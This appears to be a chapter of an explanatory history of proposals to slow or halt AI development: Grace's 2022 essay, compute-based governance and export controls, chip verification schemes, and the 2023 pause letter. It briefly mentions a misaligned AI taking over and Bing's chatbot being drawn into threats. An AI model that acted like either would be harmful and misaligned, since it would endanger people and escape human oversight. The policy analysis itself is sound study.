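Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022. She was unsure whether any particular slowdown was wise but guessed that some were. She argued most firmly that the field had a double standard about ambition. People had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and when this proved too hard, they dismissed a slowdown because it would require coordinating many people. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged by technical obstacles in 2005, she wrote, the field would not exist. She thought it far from obvious that slowing AI was harder than making it safe before anyone built a dangerous version.

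The criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether the next person or dollar should go to safety research or to slowing AI down. Both are very hard, but one may still be harder than the other, and a small group of mathematicians and programmers may be better at research than at politics. The criticism does weaken the case for rejecting a slowdown without estimating how hard it would be, while devoting careers to safety research.

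Grace then argued that people do not always pursue valuable technologies. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Caution or ethical concern has also held back nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning. Even without an explicit agreement, many countries avoid genetically modifying people, although doing it might give them an advantage, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Valuable work can stall even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

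These cases refute the claim that economic incentives always win. They are weaker evidence that a slowdown of AI would be enough, because Grace chose examples of restraint, and most of them were not ruined by a few violations. One reader pointed out that countries had restrained nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons, even though weapons are more dangerous. Another researcher, John Wentworth, had earlier raised the counterexample of "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments had not banned them even though a pandemic had just shown what a virus could do, so he asked why they would ban dangerous AI.

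### Coordination without a world government

Many opponents of a slowdown pictured a treaty that every country would be tempted to break. Grace replied that people often coordinate without a treaty. For example, almost everybody avoids eating sand because they know it is a bad idea. People who admire Victorian clothes do not wear them to work because nobody else does. Norms about acceptable speech can spread when people punish both violators and those who fail to punish violators.

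If building powerful AI would probably kill the builder, people would have a selfish reason to avoid it, as they do with eating sand, and spreading accurate information might be enough to prevent it. If information were not enough, stigma could discourage researchers who did not fully share the concern, and countries could separately adopt similar laws. Grace was more optimistic than her colleagues about persuading people. The median AI researcher in her surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and she found that taxi drivers were often already convinced of the danger.

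The sand comparison works only if people can recognise the dangerous step. One reader objected that developers decide whether to build a model 1% better than the last, and that most such steps bring better products and kill nobody. Nobody knows which step would be fatal. If 99 laboratories judge the next step too risky and one does not, that laboratory can still go ahead. Informal norms therefore need an agreed threshold that everyone can recognise, or an authority that can restrain the most optimistic developer.

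Yudkowsky had criticised Bill Joy for writing as if humanity could decide together. Grace also argued that opponents of a slowdown often assumed a "we" that was too small, such as the United States or the AI safety community. If safety researchers could not campaign without losing friends in the companies, other people could. If only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China was well placed to propose that both slow down.

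### Grace's game

Grace used a simple game to challenge the assumption that AI development is an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1, and if only one builds, that player takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10 and neither can take anything from the other.

Each cell gives A's payoff first. If only one player builds, that player loses 1 by building, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. The other player loses 10 either way, to the builder or to the disaster. If both build, neither can rob the other, so each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*.

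| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 − 20*p* |
| **A builds** | 9 − 20*p*, −10 | −1 − 10*p*, −1 − 10*p* |

At *p* = 50%, a player who builds alone expects −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But if the other player builds, a player expects −6 from building and −10 from holding back, so each player does best by copying the other.

Under the payoffs in the table, if the other player doesn't build, building is better than not building only if 9 − 20*p* is above 0, so *p* must be below 45%. If the other player builds, building is better only if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* must be below 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which both players build when *p* is below 45%, a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%, and a game in which neither builds when it is above 90%.

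In a stag hunt, how much trust the players need depends on the risk of disaster, *p*. If A thinks B will build with probability *r*, building is better than holding back by 9 − 20*p* + 10*pr*. At a 50% risk of disaster, A should build if it sees more than a 20% chance that B will. At a 60% risk, that threshold rises to 50%. A moderately high risk of disaster is therefore a fragile basis for restraint, since a little suspicion can restart the race.

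Disagreement about the risk makes a race harder to avoid, because one confident optimist is enough to draw in a pessimist. Suppose A puts the risk at 60% and B puts it at 10%. B will build whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will build too. Grace acknowledged that holding back makes little sense against an opponent who is racing by mistake, and recommended talking to the opponent.

The game is very simple, with only two players, who move once and cannot trade speed for safety. It also treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If disaster meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 8%, but the threshold for following a builder would stay at 90%, because A cannot prevent the disaster by holding back. This assumes that a second builder adds no risk. With a loss of 100, if A's entry raised the risk from 50% to 55%, A would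 do slightly better to stay out. The only benefit of AI in the game is taking what the other side has. If success gave each player a further 10, building alone would be worthwhile up to a risk of about 63%.

Grace explored that tradeoff in a spreadsheet. In one example, an unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your opponent does no safety work but benefits from half of yours, and would waste a good outcome 5% of the time. Racing gives you an even chance of winning, while investing fully in safety gives you none, yet investing in safety is the better choice. It gains about 7 percentage points by halving the 14% chance of a bad outcome, and loses about 2.5 by guaranteeing that your opponent wins. The result depends on how much of your safety research your opponent uses. If it were less than about a fifth, racing would be better than investing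 fully in safety. Grace doubted that her models were very good, but they show that having a worse rival is not by itself a reason to race.

### How the field responded

Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, had two main objections to a slowdown. It would build up an overhang of unused chips and better algorithms, which could make it easier for a later, misaligned AI to take over. It would also restrict careful developers most, because if the public demanded limits on AGI companies, the rules might bind those with safety teams and miss competitors who said they were only making powerful tools. Shah also thought his own time was better spent on alignment techniques.

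The second objection is strong against public shaming and voluntary promises but weaker against a law that covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its maker calls it. The first objection depends on what a slowdown stops, since advances in chips and algorithms accumulate only if people keep working on them.

Other readers thought Grace underestimated governments' enthusiasm for AI. One argued that policymakers and most experts still considered the danger too speculative to outweigh the gains, and that evidence that could change their minds would help more than acting as if they already agreed.

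Opinion in the field did change. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* calls Grace's essay "seminal" and reports that slowing AI has since become a far more popular position. A later reviewer on LessWrong guessed that the essay had been very influential, and recalled a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared. The essay's own effect is hard to measure because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and millions of people were discovering how capable AI had become.

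The same reviewer agreed with most of Grace's arguments but disliked much of the campaigning that followed. Campaigners had gained support by warning about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. The reviewer thought such arguments would count against a large share of new technology, which had done humanity enormous good. The reviewer also found it hard to join an alliance without absorbing the allies' beliefs. One of Grace's readers also pointed out a practical problem with Alexander's proposed coalition. A privacy movement that considers extinction by AI nonsense will ask for privacy rules and has no reason to insist on limits to the size of models.

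## How dependence on scarce chips changed what could be enforced

Computing power became cheaper after 2001, as Yudkowsky had expected, but the leading AI projects became even harder for a lone hacker to match. Researchers found that larger models trained on more data were more capable, and companies raised their spending much faster than chip prices fell.

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network trained in about six days on two gaming graphics cards. Developers of leading models now use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by only about 49% a year since 2023. Developers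 have made up the difference by spending more, and the cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Few organisations can afford this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers. A few Chinese companies are close behind.

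Yudkowsky's forecast still holds for any fixed level of capability. Almost anyone could now train the 2012 network at home, for example. The forecast failed for the most advanced models because they kept getting more capable. How this affects a halt depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Governments have perhaps ten developers to watch if only models beyond today's best are dangerous, but if a model that led the field two years ago is already dangerous, the number of people able to build one grows every year.

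### The supply chain

Anyone who wants AI chips depends on a series of suppliers, and at several stages one company or country can cut everybody else off.

| Stage | Suppliers | Who could cut buyers off |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | One, ASML | The Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Chiefly TSMC, though Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants | Taiwan, and the United States through American equipment |
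| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Chip design | Chiefly Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | The United States, except for Huawei |
| Data centres | Many owners in many countries | Each host government |

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machine, which weighs 165 tons and makes features smaller than a virus. ASML has never delivered one to China. Chipmakers without one can expose each layer several times on older machines, but this is slower and wastes more chips.

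TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that these four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A government that cut off the supply of these wafers would therefore do far more damage to other industries than to AI.

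High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better target. It consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working, and manufacturers make it almost exclusively for AI. The four designers bought nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025. All three manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Nvidia is easier to do without. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, but a large customer that loses access to them can design its own, as Google and Amazon have done. Data centres are the least concentrated stage, but they are hard to hide because a single chip draws about 1,000 watts. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

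The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop nearly all new supply of AI chips if they agreed to. They could do little about the chips buyers already have. Designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025, and developers typically keep using a leading chip to train frontier models until almost four years after its release. These governments also earn a great deal from the industry, so they might not want to cut off every buyer, including their own companies.

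### The export controls and their record

The United States first used this leverage on a large scale on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced ones. The rules also covered foreign factories that used American technology, including TSMC's. The US government wanted to slow China's military modernisation and did not present the controls as a step towards halting AI.

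Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The government tightened the limits in 2023. In December 2024 it restricted HBM as well, but Chinese buyers stocked up first, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month alone.

US policy on chip exports then began to shift back and forth. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and told the company three months later that it could resume them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a share of the revenue. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Information's *U.S.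 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again to close a gap that had been open for four years. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule in force since 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), requires new export licences. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule applies to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

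Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Since 2024, American investigators have been looking into foreign companies they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, including Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore.

Supporters and opponents of a halt can both use this record. The controls kept China short of chips despite its government's opposition, which critics of relinquishment in 2000 would hardly have expected of a restriction on computing. But the controls leaked badly, and Washington relaxed them when sales looked more valuable than restraint. Under a mutual halt, a participating government that feared its rivals' secret projects would have a reason to help catch smugglers, which China has not had under the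 U.S. controls.

### Compute as a means of regulation

The controls were aimed at one country, but some researchers proposed using chips to check what every developer was doing. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the general case in "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. They are detectable because tens of thousands of them need a large building and a great deal of electricity, and excludable because a government can stop a delivery and the buyer cannot download a replacement. They are also countable, and few companies make them, so for AI they are the scarce, measurable thing that Joy had been unable to name.

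Outsiders can already detect data centres to some extent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. The analysts didn't need the owner's permission, but they couldn't see what the chips were computing. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions.

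Yonadav Shavit had addressed that problem in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Under his proposal, each chip would occasionally save in its memory a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and check that each one matched a recorded run. They could repeat parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

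Inspectors can probably detect a large secret run by checking a small random sample of a developer's chips. If the run uses a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *k* of them, they miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If the developer owns a million, that is 2.9% of the total, and inspectors who sample 100 chips will catch the run about 95% of the time.

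The calculation assumes that no one has tampered with the chips. Shavit's scheme needs firmware that the owner cannot alter, even when the owner is a government with its own chip laboratories, and he listed several parts of the scheme that still required research. Chips already in use would also have to be found and fitted with the firmware. Sastry and colleagues worried that a government with this much control over computing could abuse it to invade privacy or concentrate power, and they recommended leaving consumer hardware and small projects alone.

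Lawmakers have adopted only the simplest part of the idea, a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and a California law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26. Neither law requires anything to be installed on chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using such thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then testing those models. An inaccurate threshold is acceptable if it only triggers a test, but not if it bans larger runs, because developers may lawfully build anything below it.

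As spending rises, more models cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. But better methods also make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

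### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many test results into a single capability scale to compare models that had never been given the same test. They estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient each year. Some earlier estimates were closer to three times.

If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, it will need 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10^24, a hundredth of the original, when *g*^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *g*. That takes about 2.6 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year and 4.2 years if it improves threefold. The table below gives the hardware needed for a 100-day run, with H100s at their 2022 price of $34,000 each.

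| Operations needed | Reached at sixfold | Reached at threefold | H100s | Cost of chips | Power for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Now | Now | 29,000 | $1 billion | 29 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 2,900 | $100 million | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 290 | $10 million | 290 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 29 | $1 million | 29 kilowatts |

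Satellites can find the project in the first row, but the one in the last row would fit in a few server cabinets. Inspections get harder at the same rate as the runs get smaller. To catch a run of 290 chips among a million with 95% probability, inspectors must sample about 10,000 chips instead of 100. Cheaper chips make the cost fall even faster. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the price of the capability falls almost ninefold a year, and $1 billion becomes $10 million in about two years.

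The real decline may be slower for a small, hidden project. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of the network for each input makes a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient, but makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times more efficient. A rate measured on frontier training runs would then overstate how quickly the same capability becomes available to someone with 290 chips.

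The rates also come from years in which companies paid thousands of researchers to look for improvements and gave them huge clusters for experiments. A halt that took away those clusters would probably slow the search, and the draft treaties that restrict research as well as training are meant to slow it further. AI could speed it up, since models now do a growing share of the research.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed they used more. The company's cofounder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting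 point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Someone replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and guessed that one of them, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26. If so, the most dangerous capabilities may still need a large and visible cluster for a while. Even then, they estimated that methods discovered in 2026 would reduce the compute needed for a model of the same level to 10^26.

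### Scattered chips and longer thinking

Developers can spread their chips across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Splitting the work did not hide it, because the sites were enormous and had fast connections. Splitting is a greater threat to enforcement when runs are smaller. Someone with 290 chips could divide them among twenty offices and lose some time to slow connections. Dividing 29,000 chips into groups of the same size would take 2,000 offices.

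A second change weakens thresholds further. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

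Some of these gains show up very little in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises data in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A law can deal with this by counting the compute from every stage of training. It is harder to count what happens afterwards, when a user gives a finished model more time to think or connects it to tools. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives coding environments and web search as examples of such tools.

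But models also need chips to think for longer. A thief who stole the weights of a leading model would need a data centre to run thousands of copies on hard problems. Reasoning models therefore make a limit on the size of training runs less informative, but give governments another reason to track chips.

### Chinese chips

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain, but China is building its own. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's circuits at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the performance of an H100.

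Memory is an even tighter limit. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained foreign parts that the company had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so developers prefer Western ones when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

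These comparisons show who is likely to win a race for computing power, but they are less useful for judging a halt, which depends on absolute quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output but in theory enough for 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines one company's claim to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can already train very large models without Nvidia.

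Export controls alone therefore cannot keep China from training models as large as most of those Anthropic released in 2026. China would have to agree to a halt. If it did, inspectors would have few factories to watch, and the shortage of memory would make it harder to build up a large secret stock of chips.

### Open-weight models

Controls on chips can limit who trains a powerful model, but people can use open-weight models without paying to train them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a composite of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

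Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in hacking and computer defence. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap wider.

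Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments cannot take them back, and people can adapt the model with far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. A halt would therefore have to start before anyone published a dangerous model. If governments recognised the danger only when a closed model went on sale, they might have three to seven months before people could download a similar model.

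The lag also limits what one country could gain by stopping alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot would now need about three months to match the best public American models. Going beyond them might take longer, because distillation, the technique of learning from a leading model's outputs, only helps developers who are behind.

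## The pause letter of March 2023

Few people outside the field had heard of the idea of slowing AI when Katja Grace defended it in December 2022, but three months later it was front-page news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by one estimate 100 million people were using it within about two months. On 7 February Microsoft put a similar chatbot into its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasted of having made Google "dance". Users soon got Bing's chatbot to produce threats and declarations of love. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking the industry to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4.

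### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

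During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of training compute, and said that point had come.

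The letter's proposal was far more specific than Bill Joy's call to limit the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". It named an activity that only a handful of companies could carry out and gave a starting date, but it left three important things undefined.

One question was what "more powerful" than GPT-4 meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute as a proxy and setting a threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell what threshold would match the model.

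The signatories also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Yonadav Shavit published a scheme for checking training runs the same month, but no inspection agency existed to use it.

The letter was least clear about when the pause would end. Companies might resume without the safety rules if it ended after six months, but waiting until the rules were ready might take decades, because nobody knew how to meet the standard the signatories had set. The institute conceded that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build political will for them. This vagueness would have made an actual agreement harder to write, but it probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who wanted a brief delay and people who wanted an indefinite halt could both support it.

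A strict six-month pause might not have changed OpenAI's plans. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the letter's wording while it bought chips, improved its algorithms and prepared the next training run.

### Who signed, and why

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with several outsiders, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

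Some early signatures were false. People had shared the letter before its planned release, when anyone could add a name without proof of identity. The list briefly included Altman, Bill Gates and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and said staff had removed them and tightened their checks.

Many of the genuine signatories did not expect a pause. For Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 responses, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". They signed because they thought the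 industry was moving too fast, and they wanted to alert regulators and the public or give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. (The students put the number of signatures above 50,000, perhaps counting names the institute had not yet checked.)

The sample is small, and people willing to discuss their doubts may have been more likely to reply. Still, not everyone who signed the letter wanted to halt AI.

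Grace signed too. She told the podcast Hear This Idea that a letter that failed but attracted attention would help the next attempt. Her interviewers suggested that campaigners might have a fixed stock of credibility and waste it by raising the alarm too early. Grace thought credibility was more like a bet, in which campaigners gain more of it if people later decide they were right. She expected AI to keep looking frightening, so she thought the odds were good.

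### Present harms

The letter's first citation was the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they welcomed some of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that AI's harms were already here and came from decisions by people and companies, and they wanted regulators to require transparency and prevent worker exploitation.

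In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The institute pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons.

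Tegmark's answer addresses the charge of indifference but not the choice of a pause as the remedy. A company that discriminated with an existing model could have continued throughout the pause. The letter's other proposals, such as those on liability and auditing, would have done more for the people Gebru and her colleagues were worried about, but the pause got more press attention.

### The case against any halt

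Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed the pause in an online conversation in April. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called the pause "a new wave of obscurantism". He was willing to regulate products that might endanger the public, but not research, and he compared a pause to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press. Ng thought a model better than GPT-4 would help many people in education and health care, so delaying it would do harm. He also thought a voluntary pause was impractical and a government-imposed one would be even worse.

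Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng both expected human-level AI to take decades. LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts before inventing the car. Ng doubted that a six-month delay would matter if the work was going to take 50 years. He accepted that biologists had been right to contain some genetic experiments in 1975, because a germ could escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic risk that an AI would.

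Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. LeCun's own distinction between research and product development also partly supported the signatories. He described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development and no longer research, so by his principles a government could regulate it. But he would have waited until the product reached the public, while the signatories wanted to act before anyone trained it.

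This disagreement depends on how the first serious accident would unfold. LeCun wanted developers to try products on a small scale, look for real harm and correct it, as engineers had done with cars and aircraft. That approach works if the first failures are small and reversible. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, feared a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

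LeCun and Ng's argument that advanced AI was still far off soon became weaker. AI Impacts surveys researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to DailyAI, the researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Other critics worried about who would gain from a pause. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said it would simply benefit China. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, published on spinellis.gr, argued that a freeze at GPT-4's level would hold back OpenAI while its competitors, including companies whose employees had signed, caught up. Musk gave this suspicion some support by registering a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, though the Musk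 Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was probably right in 2023, since Google and Anthropic took most of a year to match GPT-4, but the argument doesn't hold for a longer pause.

### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under the conditions of the time.

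He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

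The airstrikes attracted the most attention, and the article came up at a White House press briefing. Some readers thought Yudkowsky had proposed using nuclear weapons. He answered that he meant conventional strikes, which the members should be willing to carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that they should announce this in advance, because a rival that expected them to back down might start a war by mistake. He added that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been frank about the consequences.

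Readers who discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that this defence covers only countries that join a treaty and so accept its penalties, whereas Yudkowsky would have bombed countries that had never joined. He conceded that this was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. One commenter pointed out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which makes the strike a weak precedent for attacking Russia or China.

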